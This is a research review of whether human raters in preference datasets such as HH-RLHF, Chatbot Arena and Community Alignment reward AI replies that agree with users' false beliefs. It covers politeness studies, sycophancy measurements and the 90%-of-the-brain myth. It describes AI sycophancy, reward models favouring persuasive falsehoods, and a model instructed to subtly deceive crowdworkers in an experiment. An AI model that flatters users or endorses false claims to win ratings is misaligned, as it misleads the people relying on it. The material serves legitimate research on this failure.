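*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) asked people how they would respond to being contradicted. The researchers showed 2,228 people a mixture of true and false political headlines and asked whether they would share each one. As soon as someone said they would share a false headline, as 1,589 people did, the researchers asked them to imagine getting a public comment on it. The direct version began "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged version began "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Both then cited the fact-checking site Snopes to dispute the story.

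People found the hedged comment more polite and less aggressive, and thought slightly better of the person who wrote it. But they didn't find it more helpful or informative, were no more likely to say they would reply, and didn't revise their view of the article any further. Crowdworkers who read people's replies saw slightly more acceptance in those to the hedged comment, but the difference just missed statistical significance.

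The hedge made the comment seem less rude but no more useful, though the hypothesis about raters often merges these two judgments. If rudeness strongly affected people's whole impression, as in the halo effect that Müller and colleagues found among outside raters, helpfulness ratings should have risen along with politeness ratings. They may have risen by too little to detect, since Martel and colleagues warn that many of their estimates are imprecise and don't prove that style has no effect. Still, the finding suggests that the wording of a rating question matters, because raters who have to pick the more helpful response may give less weight to tone than raters who have to pick the one they like better.

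The hedge in this experiment was also weaker than the one in reply C. The commenter sounded unsure but still reported that Snopes had checked the story and found it false. Reply C cites nobody and never says that the claim is false.

People who did better on a test of reflective thinking accepted corrections more readily, as did those who scored higher on open-mindedness, whether the comment was direct or hedged. A company's choice of raters may therefore affect how corrections score, even if the assistant's level of politeness stays the same.

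The two experiments suggest that onlookers and the person contradicted both notice tone, but that it doesn't determine what either group believes. They can't show which group minds bluntness more, because Bode and colleagues compared insults with plain statements about milk, while Martel and colleagues compared certainty with doubt about political news. Martel's participants also had little to lose, since they only imagined sharing the headline, may not have believed it, and knew the commenter was fictional.

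Real corrections may go worse. In American Libraries, the journalist Arianne Cohen describes a field test in which MIT researchers tried to correct 2,000 Twitter users who had posted false news stories. The corrections were polite, but Cohen writes that the researchers advised against correcting people publicly. Politeness evidently wasn't enough to make the corrections go well, and the test can't show whether it helped at all because there was no blunt version for comparison.

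### Sounding receptive

The tone of one message in a disagreement can affect the messages that follow. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with an opposing view. A person can use such language without giving up their own position.

Researchers built an algorithm to find the words and phrases that make a message read as receptive. These include phrases that acknowledge the other person's view, such as "I understand that …", an example The Journalist's Resource gives in describing a later review by Julia Minson and Frances Chen. Minson teaches the style under the acronym HEAR, which stands for hedging claims, emphasizing agreement, acknowledging the other person's view and reframing points in positive terms. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, the algorithm's scores closely match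 those of human raters.

Yeomans and colleagues tested the measure on government executives discussing contentious policies with someone who disagreed. Here the judges included the person contradicted. Executives whom their partners or the algorithm rated as more receptive also came across as better teammates, advisers and workplace representatives. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict any of this. Good intentions apparently have little effect unless the other person can recognize them in the wording, which makes receptiveness easier to apply to an AI assistant than a theory based on speakers' intentions.

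On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptively at the start of a discussion received fewer personal attacks from the editors who disagreed with them. This evidence is more convincing than a politeness score in one respect, because it comes from how people behaved after being contradicted, not from asking them how they felt. But editors who write receptively may also choose milder disputes or make better arguments, so their wording may not be why they received fewer attacks.

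The researchers addressed part of this problem with an experiment, in which they turned their findings into a "receptiveness recipe" for writers. Readers saw writers who followed it as more desirable partners for future collaboration and found their messages more persuasive. A message that seems persuasive doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, though. In the experiments on Twitter corrections, gentler wording changed how a message came across without changing beliefs. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* is a later paper on the same style, and its title gives the main claim, that people who are treated receptively tend to respond in the same way.

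The recipe is less helpful for choosing between replies B and C because it combines softening with hedging. That does little harm in a policy debate, where each side may have a point and expressing some doubt is honest, but hedging or emphasizing agreement could mislead on a settled question like the idle 90%.

Receptiveness is also different from politeness. According to the Harvard slides, people who try to sound receptive without guidance become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person said. Reply B has this weakness: it thanks the user and excuses the mistake, but doesn't address why they asked. A more receptive version might read: "I can see why you'd want to train that spare capacity, but there isn't any: people use all of their brain." This corrects the user as firmly as B does, but also responds to their goal. A rater might prefer it to B for that reason, not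 because it is gentler.

### Guessing what someone else wants to hear

Stand-in raters have to guess how someone else would take a correction. People make a similar guess when they decide whether to give feedback, and they often underestimate how much the other person wants it, according to Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) in *"Just Letting You Know…" Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback*. In a pilot study, researchers with lipstick, chocolate or marker on their faces handed out surveys on a university campus. Only four of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark mentioned it. Many of the others said they hadn't wanted to seem rude or to embarrass the researcher.

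In the first experiment, 721 people imagined either noticing a colleague's workplace problem, such as a mispronounced name or repeated errors in a report, or having the problem themselves. Those with the problem rated their wish to hear about it at 7.66 out of 10, while those who noticed it guessed 6.16. People underestimated the wish for feedback more when the problem was serious (7.55 against 5.34) than when it was minor (7.78 against 6.97).

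People underestimated how much others would value their criticism even when they knew them well. In another experiment, with 50 pairs of friends, roommates or romantic partners, one member of each pair gave the other real criticism, for example about driving recklessly or not doing the dishes. 86% of the receivers would have chosen to hear it, but only 48% of the givers would have chosen to give it. The receivers valued the criticism about as much afterwards as they had expected to, so their stated openness was sincere. The givers still underestimated its value after the conversation.

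The fourth experiment is the most relevant to raters. Participants recalled an occasion when they had noticed someone's mistake and kept quiet, or when they had made a mistake and nobody had told them. Those who had made the mistake rated their wish to know at 7.80, but those who had noticed one guessed that the other person's wish to know was only 4.21. The guess was 5.06 among those who first imagined a third person giving the feedback, and 5.75 among those who first imagined having made the mistake themselves and wrote down how they would feel.

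Imagining someone else as the speaker, which puts people roughly in the position of an outside rater, closed about 24% of the gap. Imagining the mistake as their own, which makes them more like a stand-in rater, closed about 43%. If the comparison holds, stand-in raters should judge users' wishes better than outsiders do but still underestimate how much users want to know. Before guessing, the participants also had to write about their feelings and say how much they would want to know, which is more help than most raters get.

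In all four experiments, people underestimated how valuable the feedback would be, but they didn't consistently overestimate how uncomfortable it would be. Their guesses about discomfort were too high in two experiments, too low in another, and about right among the friends and partners. A stand-in rater who marks down reply A may therefore judge the discomfort fairly well but underestimate how useful the reply is. Asking raters what the user will do with the answer might fix that, but telling them that users can take criticism wouldn't help.

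Wanting to know about a mistake is different from wanting to hear that a belief is false. The participants who recalled their own mistakes already accepted that they had made them, and the researchers deliberately studied fixable problems. A user who believes in the idle 90% could sincerely want corrections in general and still reject this one.

Francesca Gino is a co-author of this work and of the original receptiveness paper. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers. She denies the misconduct. Abi-Esber and colleagues credit her with a supporting role in the ideas and the writing, and don't list her among those who ran the experiments or analysed the data.

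### From human speakers to AI assistants

Findings about how particular words sound probably apply best to AI responses. The annotators who scored Wikipedia requests saw two sentences of text, so they had little besides the wording to judge by. An outside rater who reads "in fact" or "thanks" in an AI response may hear much the same tone.

Findings about how much people resent that tone are harder to apply to AI assistants, because resentment depends partly on who is speaking. A stranger who corrects a tweet does so uninvited and may be showing off. Martel and colleagues included the wish to project a certain image among the motives that participants could attribute to the commenter. A user who asks an assistant a question has invited a reply, and probably doesn't suspect the assistant of vanity. Tweets and Wikipedia discussions also have an audience, unlike most chats, so user-raters may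 mind a correction from an assistant less than one from a person.

Courtesy may also help an assistant less than it helps a person. Executives who sounded receptive gained a reputation as good colleagues, which matters when people expect to work together again, but a rater comparing two responses isn't choosing a colleague. A person's thanks can also signal goodwill, whereas users may see an assistant's thanks as automatic.

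Tone could matter more in preference data than these experiments suggest. Each participant in Bode and colleagues' experiment saw only one version of the correction. The affirming version scored 0.24 points better than the neutral one for civility, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But a rater who compares both versions has to choose one, and if the facts are identical, a slight liking for the kinder wording may decide the choice. A reward model could then learn a preference that would be too small to detect in an experiment with a few hundred people.

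The experiments also did not offer participants a reply that took their side, as reply D does, although such a reply might earn an assistant trained on ratings the highest reward. Bode and colleagues compared corrections with silence, and Martel and colleagues compared one correction with another. To find out whether raters would choose a reply that takes their side over a correction, researchers have to look at comparisons in which one response agrees with the user more than the other does.

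## What preference datasets show about agreement and correction

In preference datasets, a rater picks between two replies to the same message, one of which may agree with the user more than the other. The experiments on Twitter corrections didn't include this comparison. The rater's choice doesn't record which reply agreed more, so researchers have to label the replies afterwards. Three research groups have used language models to do this, and all found somewhat more agreement or flattery in the preferred replies. It is harder to tell how much of that was unwarranted or whether offence influenced the raters' choices.

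### Matching the user's beliefs

Sharma and colleagues did the earliest of these analyses, in 2023. They took about 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and asked GPT-4 roughly two dozen questions about each pair, such as which response was more truthful, more polite, funnier, or more in agreement with the beliefs, biases and preferences that the user had stated or implied. They scored each answer +1 if response A had more of the quality, −1 if response B did, and 0 if the two were similar.

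A logistic regression then estimated how much each quality contributed to raters' choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …))

Each φ is one of the numbers from GPT-4, and each α is the weight the regression gives to the corresponding quality. The regression was Bayesian, with a starting assumption that every weight was close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. This assumption keeps chance patterns from producing large weights.

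The regression, which used a short list of crude labels, predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data was right about as often, at about 72%.

No single quality changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the researchers dropped a sixth of the data or one of the other qualities from the regression. Truthfulness also had a positive weight. Reply D, which offers exercises for the idle 90% of the brain, would gain from matching the user's belief and lose on truthfulness, and reply A, the blunt refutation, would do the opposite. If both weights were 0.24, the two effects would cancel out and raters would split evenly between the replies,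 other things being equal. The result therefore means only that agreement could make up for some untruth, not that raters preferred agreement to truth.

The regression included politeness, friendliness and empathy as separate qualities, so belief-matching predicted choices even between responses that GPT-4 labelled equally polite. If raters disliked disagreement only because it tends to be worded rudely, holding politeness constant should have removed most of the effect. This is some evidence against the idea that tone alone explains the effect, but it isn't strong, because GPT-4 may have missed slights that raters noticed, and in Brown and Levinson's theory even a courteous contradiction threatens face.

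A bigger problem is that the question about agreement combined beliefs with preferences. A response that gives a vegetarian a recipe without meat matches the user's preferences but isn't sycophantic. The regression can't separate that kind of agreement from going along with a false belief, such as by telling a user how to activate the unused 90% of the brain.

### Protecting the user's face

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, started from Goffman's idea of face. They define social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's face and measure four kinds:

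- Validation: the response endorses the user's feelings or point of view.
- Indirectness: it hedges or makes vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- Framing: it accepts the user's assumptions without questioning them.
- Moral: it tells whichever side of a conflict is asking that they are in the right.

Cheng and colleagues treat avoiding a correction as protecting negative face, but Brown and Levinson list contradiction as a threat to positive face. This difference in classification doesn't affect the measurements.

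Most of their work tests how AI assistants behave, but one part uses the first three measures to compare responses that raters preferred with those they rejected. GPT-4o labeled each response yes or no on each measure. In a check on 450 examples, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on every measure. One set of comparisons came from 1,445 requests for advice in the LMSys, UltraFeedback and PRISM datasets. The other was a random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF.

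| Measure | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences in validation and indirectness were statistically significant, but the differences in framing were not. Framing is the measure most relevant to corrections, since reply D accepts the user's assumption and reply A rejects it. On this evidence, raters chose slightly warmer and vaguer responses but had no preference for responses that did not challenge the user's assumptions.

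Cheng and colleagues conclude that training on these preference datasets rewards social sycophancy. The reward would be small, because the differences range from one to six points. The differences may also come from other factors, such as length or quality, which the comparison didn't hold constant. In addition, UltraFeedback's ratings come from a language model, not from people.

### Deciding when agreement is warranted

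If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a good response agrees. A dataset full of true user claims would therefore show a preference for agreement even if its raters cared only about accuracy. To deal with this problem, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta built a grader that evaluates the user's claim before it evaluates the response. The grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the main analysis.

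The grader first labels every claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It also estimates how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a wrong answer could do. It then places each response on a seven-step scale:

| Score | Type of response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strong challenge |
| 1 | Soft challenge |
| 2 | Clarifying questions |
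| 3 | Neutral |
| 4 | Omission of relevant concerns |
| 5 | Implicit validation |
| 6 | Explicit validation |

Finally, it combines the two judgments. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correction counts as inappropriate agreement, and strongly challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

Reply A would score 0. Reply D would probably score 5, because it builds on the myth without saying outright that it is true. Reply B thanks the user before calling the claim false, but it should score the same as A because the scale measures a response's position rather than its warmth. One of the researchers' examples supports this reading: a user whose daughter became ill from mould plans to use several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. The recommended answer opens with sympathy, then objects to the fake reviews, and the researchers class it as a strong challenge. Since blunt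 and softened corrections get the same score, the agreement gap can't show whether softening helps.

Three of the researchers checked the grader on 299 responses, and it matched their majority view on inappropriate agreement 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged a response that most of them had cleared. Judging which of two responses agrees more with the user was harder. When the researchers graded the same pairs with two other models, any two of the three graders gave the same answer for only 54% to 61% of pairs, counting a tie as an answer.

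Raters leaned toward agreement in every dataset, according to all three graders. Random grading errors tend to shrink the measured preference, so the true one may be somewhat stronger. But the graders may also share a bias, for instance if they all mistake helpful answers for agreeable ones.

### The size of the preference

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. In Community Alignment, raters chose one response out of four, so each choice became three pairs. The agreement gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less. The last column shows the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the rater chose the response that agreed more with the user.

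| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Agreement gap (points) | More agreeable response won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

For HH-RLHF, the last figure is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9) ≈ 59%. The gap is larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena only because fewer HH-RLHF pairs are ties. A reward model that learned nothing else from these pairs would score the more agreeable response about 0.36 higher in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but only 0.10 in Community Alignment.

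The 59% is slightly above the 56% that Sharma and colleagues' strongest effects imply. The two figures should differ somewhat, because their regression held other qualities constant and this comparison doesn't. A response that agrees with the user may also be more relevant or better written.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider the overall preference weak. As further evidence, they note that raters in Community Alignment chose the single most agreeable of the four responses only 5.3% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often there was a single most agreeable response. If there was one in about a fifth of the choices, random picking would also give roughly 5%.

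### Unwarranted agreement and unwarranted pushback

The overall gap includes agreement with true claims. To isolate harmful agreement, the researchers counted pairs in which only one response agreed inappropriately, and did the same for inappropriate pushback.

| Dataset | Only the preferred response agreed inappropriately | Only the other did | Only the preferred response pushed back inappropriately | Only the other did |
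|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

For inappropriate agreement, the gaps are only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment, mainly because the two responses usually got the same verdict. When only one of them agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take the small gaps as a sign that raters' preference for agreement weakens when the agreement is unwarranted. It did weaken in Chatbot Arena, but in HH-RLHF raters favoured unwarranted agreement almost as often as agreement in general.

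Raters also disliked being challenged when they were right. When only one response challenged a valid claim, raters rejected it 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 59% in HH-RLHF and 61% in Community Alignment. Some of the overall preference for agreement is therefore a reasonable objection to bad corrections. In Chatbot Arena, this objection was much stronger than the preference for unwarranted agreement.

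Training on reasonable choices could still produce a model that agrees with false claims. Suppose that 80% of the claims in a dataset are true, and raters choose the agreeable response 60% of the time for these. For the 20% that are false, they choose the correction 55% of the time. Overall, the agreeable response wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% = 57% of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones would score agreement about 0.28 higher for all of them, even the false claims, where raters preferred correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of overgeneralisation and suggest rebalancing the data to include enough cases in which correction is right. They didn't train a model on these human choices, so they couldn't measure how much a reward model would overgeneralise.

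### False claims and users who seem closed to disagreement

The researchers also divided the pairs by the kind of claim the user made. When a message contained several claims, they classified it by the least valid one.

| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
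| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena clearly preferred agreement when the user's claim was valid and factual. When the claim was moral and invalid, the results differed by dataset. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement almost disappeared, as expected if raters object to unwarranted agreement. In Community Alignment, raters chose the less agreeable response slightly more often. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement grew to 23.4 points, the largest figure in the table.

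A Chatbot Arena voter who calls a plan for revenge fair might resent a reply that objects to the plan, or might just think the reply is mistaken. A grader who calls a moral claim invalid is making a judgment, and a rater could disagree with that judgment in good faith.

The table omits invalid factual claims, the category that includes the claim about the idle 90%. Among Community Alignment's raters in the United States, the researchers report a gap of +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. Politeness theory would suggest the opposite pattern, because a person's face depends more on their view of themselves than on facts about the world. But the two figures rest on only 125 and 89 choices, so either could be wrong by about ten points. They are also among the most extreme of 16 results, and extreme results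 often shrink with more data.

The user's apparent openness to disagreement had a more consistent effect. The grader rated openness as low when users wanted validation, were defensive or treated the matter as settled, and as high when they invited criticism. For valid claims, the gap was larger with closed users than with open ones in all three datasets:

| Valid claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
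|---|---|---|---|
| User seems closed to disagreement | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| User seems open to disagreement | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |

This result fits the face-threat hypothesis best. Someone who has declared a matter settled has more face to lose from being contradicted than someone who is only asking. But that person is also more certain of being right, and would reject a contradiction as false without feeling insulted, which in these cases would be correct.

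When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters leaned slightly toward the less agreeable response (a gap of −3.5 points), even though they had the largest preference for agreement on invalid moral claims. The gap favored agreement in HH-RLHF (+6.7) and Community Alignment (+4.1).

The stakes of a message had no consistent effect on the gap. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was wider for high-stakes messages than for low-stakes ones (16.3 points versus 7.8), but in HH-RLHF it was narrower (2.9 versus 12.5). Brown and Levinson argue that people can be blunt without being rude when a matter is urgent, which would explain the HH-RLHF result but not the Chatbot Arena one.

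### Who was rating

These gaps can reflect personal offence only if the raters were the people being corrected. This was the case in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two replies to their own messages. The replies usually come from different models, so they can differ in style, length and competence as well as in how far they agree with the user.

The crowdworkers for HH-RLHF were also user-raters, because they rated responses to messages they had written themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead describe them as playing a simulated user. That description is partly accurate, because Anthropic paid them to come up with tasks and they may not have believed every myth they asked about.

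Bai and colleagues told the helpfulness workers to choose the more "helpful and honest" response, and mostly left them to decide what that meant. A worker who followed this instruction should have favoured an accurate correction even if it was unwelcome.

A separate group of workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful response from each pair. Their messages are weak evidence of how people react to being corrected, because a worker who asks for help with a bank robbery isn't expressing a sincere belief. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by using only the helpfulness data. A random sample of the whole dataset, such as the one Cheng and colleagues describe, could include both kinds of conversation.

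Community Alignment is the hardest dataset to interpret because Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report who wrote the messages. They report only that its raters came from five countries and that its purpose is to study diverse values. If the raters were judging replies to other people's messages, they would have had no face to protect, and politeness theory would predict the small gap. But the datasets differ in many other ways, so comparing them isn't a safe test of this explanation. For example, about 37% of the Community Alignment examples involve the user's view of themselves, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Language doesn't explain the small gap, which was only 0.7 points among the English examples.

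All three research groups used HH-RLHF, so their findings don't independently confirm one another. A quirk of Anthropic's small workforce in 2022 would appear in all three sets of findings.

### Why a gap is not evidence of offence

None of these analyses used raters' own reports of feeling slighted. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to measure the politeness of responses, not raters' reactions to them. The hypothesis about offence predicts a preference for agreement, but so do other explanations.

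Raters may share the user's false belief, especially when the rater is the user, as in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. This would also produce larger gaps for confident users, who are less likely to accept a correction as true. A well-written falsehood can still persuade raters who don't hold the belief, as Sharma and colleagues found when they asked crowdworkers to judge replies to someone else's misconception.

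Raters may also prefer the more agreeable response because it gives an answer and the other doesn't. On Bhattacharjee and colleagues' scale, a response that only asks a clarifying question scores 2, and one that adopts the user's assumption and does the task scores 5. If a rater prefers the second, the pair adds to the agreement gap even though neither response corrected the user, so the gap reflects more than choices between agreement and correction.

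In HH-RLHF, the gap for valid factual claims was 14.5 points. Those users had made no factual error, so a gap can be this large without any dislike of being corrected. Some of the raters may have been annoyed at being wrongly contradicted, but they would have had good reason to reject those responses anyway. An analyst who saw only the overall gap of 10.6 points could easily attribute it to hurt feelings.

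Ties, where both responses agreed with the user to the same degree, may be more useful for studying tone. They make up 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and raters must have chosen between them for some other reason. Some of these pairs presumably contain two equally firm corrections, one warmer than the other, like replies A and B. If raters usually chose the warmer of two corrections similar in length and detail, that would be evidence that softening helps. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effect of politeness across all kinds of responses, but not among corrections alone.

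## How outside readers rate assistants that challenge the user

Preference datasets can't show whether people think less of an assistant for disagreeing, so researchers have to show people an assistant that disagrees and ask what they think of it. A few experiments have done this with outside raters, and a few with the users being contradicted. Outside raters show little sign of rating an assistant lower for disagreeing, while users show more, although offence may not be the reason.

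### Agreement, flattery and trust

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people. Across three studies, 877 online participants each read one conversation between a person and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. The chatbots in the first study hardly ever disagreed with the user, so that study couldn't test reactions to disagreement. The second and third studies, with 291 and 295 readers, used new conversations about personal and moral topics, in which the chatbot was told either to agree with the user and flatter them or to challenge their view.

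Readers noticed that the agreeing chatbot was less critical than the challenging one. On a 1-to-5 scale of uncritical agreement, they rated the agreeing chatbot 4.46 and the challenging one 2.70 in Study 2. In Study 3, the ratings were 4.20 and 3.01.

The final scale has eight items in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with their points or questioned their assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery and eagerness to please. Excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation. The table shows how each group correlated with readers' other judgments, first in Study 2 and then in Study 3. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between two ratings, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

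| Judgment of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | .34, .34 | .09, −.06 | .45, .45 |
| Trust | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |
| Quality of information | −.08, .00 | −.27, −.33 | .26, .26 |
| Intention to use | .01, .07 | −.18, −.23 | .29, .32 |

Readers did not trust a chatbot more, think better of its information or want to use it more when it seemed more agreeable, which suggests that they don't generally punish disagreement. They did find the more agreeable chatbots more empathetic, so a challenge evidently struck them as colder. This only partly supports the claim that raters see something socially lacking in a challenge, because coldness isn't quite rudeness, and the other ratings are evidence against the claim that this perception lowers the score. These readers could also separate warmth from quality, unlike the outside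 raters in Müller and colleagues' study.

Flattery reduced trust in the chatbot. An assistant that flatters the user may therefore do worse with outside readers than one that argues.

### What a correlation near zero can hide

Agreement and flattery came as a package in these conversations, because the same instruction produced both. Readers' ratings of the two correlated at .61 in Study 2 and .49 in Study 3. A penalty for disagreement could therefore be offsetting a penalty for flattery. Rehani and colleagues don't test this, but their correlations allow a rough check. If a is perceived agreement, t is trust and o is obsequiousness, the correlation between agreement and trust with obsequiousness held constant is:

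r(a,t | o) = (r(a,t) − r(a,o) · r(t,o)) / √((1 − r(a,o)²)(1 − r(t,o)²))

For Study 2, this gives a partial correlation of (−0.01 + 0.61 × 0.26) / √(0.63 × 0.93) ≈ 0.19, and for Study 3 about 0.23. Holding excitement constant as well lowers the figures to about 0.18 and 0.14. So when two chatbots seemed equally fawning, readers put slightly more trust in the one that seemed to agree more. Reply D goes along with the brain myth without flattering the user, so it might gain a little trust for agreeing without losing any for seeming obsequious.

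Pooling the readers of both chatbots creates a second difficulty. The overall correlation combines the difference between the two chatbots with differences among people who read the same one:

r(a,t) = r(c,a) · r(c,t) + w · √(1 − r(c,a)²) · √(1 − r(c,t)²)

The near-zero overall correlation between perceived agreement and trust could mean that readers trusted the challenging chatbot more or less than the agreeing one, depending on how the two ratings correlate among readers of the same chatbot. The gap in agreement ratings in Study 2 implies a correlation of about 0.74 between perceived agreement and which chatbot a person read about. If readers who liked a chatbot also judged it more agreeable, so that the correlation among readers of the same chatbot was 0.2, the challenging chatbot would have earned about 0.4 standard deviations more trust than the agreeing one. If that correlation were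 −0.2, it would have earned about 0.3 less. The article gives averages by chatbot only for the sycophancy items, so readers can't compare average trust in the two chatbots directly.

Even if w is zero, chance variation among 291 readers could hide a penalty of about 0.3 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a penalty of that size means a random reader of the agreeing chatbot would give a higher score than a random reader of the challenging one about 58% of the time. Researchers have found a similar preference in real training data, where the more agreeable response won 59% of untied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The study therefore makes a large general penalty unlikely, but can't exclude one as small as that preference.

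The conversations also had no factual answer key. Challenging someone's account of a family quarrel is different from correcting a false claim about the brain, and a reader may think the challenge is mistaken.

### Endorsements that raters overlook

Raters often don't notice when an emotional-support response challenges the user, so they can't penalize it for the challenge. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

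The researchers then measured how far each reply soothed the poster, reframed the situation or endorsed the poster's interpretation of it. Their examples include "They clearly don't respect you" for endorsement and "Is it possible there might be other reasons they responded that way?" for reframing. Both personas soothed more than the default. The friend also endorsed more and reframed less, and the therapist did the opposite.

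In the rating experiment, 94 American adults each read one post with its three replies in random order. They didn't know which persona had written which reply, or that a model had written any of them. They looked for each kind of behaviour in the replies and rated how helpful and desirable the replies were. Two annotators from a counselling programme independently coded 60 of the 90 replies, which gave the researchers a standard for comparison.

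Both annotators found an endorsement in 30 instances. Each reply had about three lay raters, and a majority of them spotted the endorsement in 18 of the 30 (60%). When both annotators found no endorsement, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time, so their main error was overlooking endorsements.

The raters also found the three personas about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. Desirability ratings didn't differ significantly either. Raters who don't notice that one reply sided with the poster and another questioned them can't be marking the second down for disagreeing. These raters had a rubric describing what to look for. Most people who compare responses for a preference dataset don't have one, so they would probably notice less.

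But the personas didn't differ enough to test how raters treat a challenge they do notice. In the full set of replies, the friend endorsed the poster's view of other people's motives, or of how things would turn out, only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist. Even if leaving out such an endorsement lowered a reply's helpfulness rating by a whole point, the therapist's average would fall by only 0.13. The experiment can't rule out a difference that small, because its estimate of the friend's advantage ranges from −0.08 to 0.27. The replies that raters saw may have differed more, since the researchers deliberately included a wide range of endorsement.

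The 60% figure is based on only 30 instances, so the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (a kappa of 0.40), so some of what the lay raters "missed" may be debatable.

None of the personas was blunt, either. The therapist soothed people more than the default did, so raters mostly saw challenges accompanied by comfort. Some of the contradiction in these replies was also welcome. Chi and colleagues count "You didn't do anything wrong here" as pushback if the poster had blamed themselves. In politeness theory, this kind of contradiction supports the poster's positive face, so even a rater who dislikes being told they are wrong may be glad to hear it.

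### Raters who cannot check the facts

The misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues deals with factual errors, which makes it closer to the choice between replies A and D. The researchers assembled 266 misconceptions, including the claim that people typically use ten percent of their brain. In each prompt, the user stated one as their own belief and asked for a comment. There were three kinds of reply:

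- A bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- An explained correction, a paragraph that refutes the misconception.
- A sycophantic reply, a paragraph that argues persuasively for it.

The comparison favored the sycophantic replies. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections.

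Crowdworkers compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic replies. Five people judged each pair, for 1,330 comparisons in total. They saw the user's message and both replies, and chose the better reply without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The win rates from their judgments appear only in a graph.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

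The crowdworkers' results fit ignorance better than politeness. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using Claude 2's estimates of how likely each one was to be true, and sycophantic replies did better at the harder levels. The hardest level includes the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational, which few crowdworkers could refute from memory. A general dislike of contradiction should have helped sycophantic replies about equally at every level, because a correction doesn't become ruder when the error is harder to spot. If anything, it should have helped most at the easiest level, which includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that the Sandy Hook school shooting never happened. People who believe these things may take a contradiction personally.

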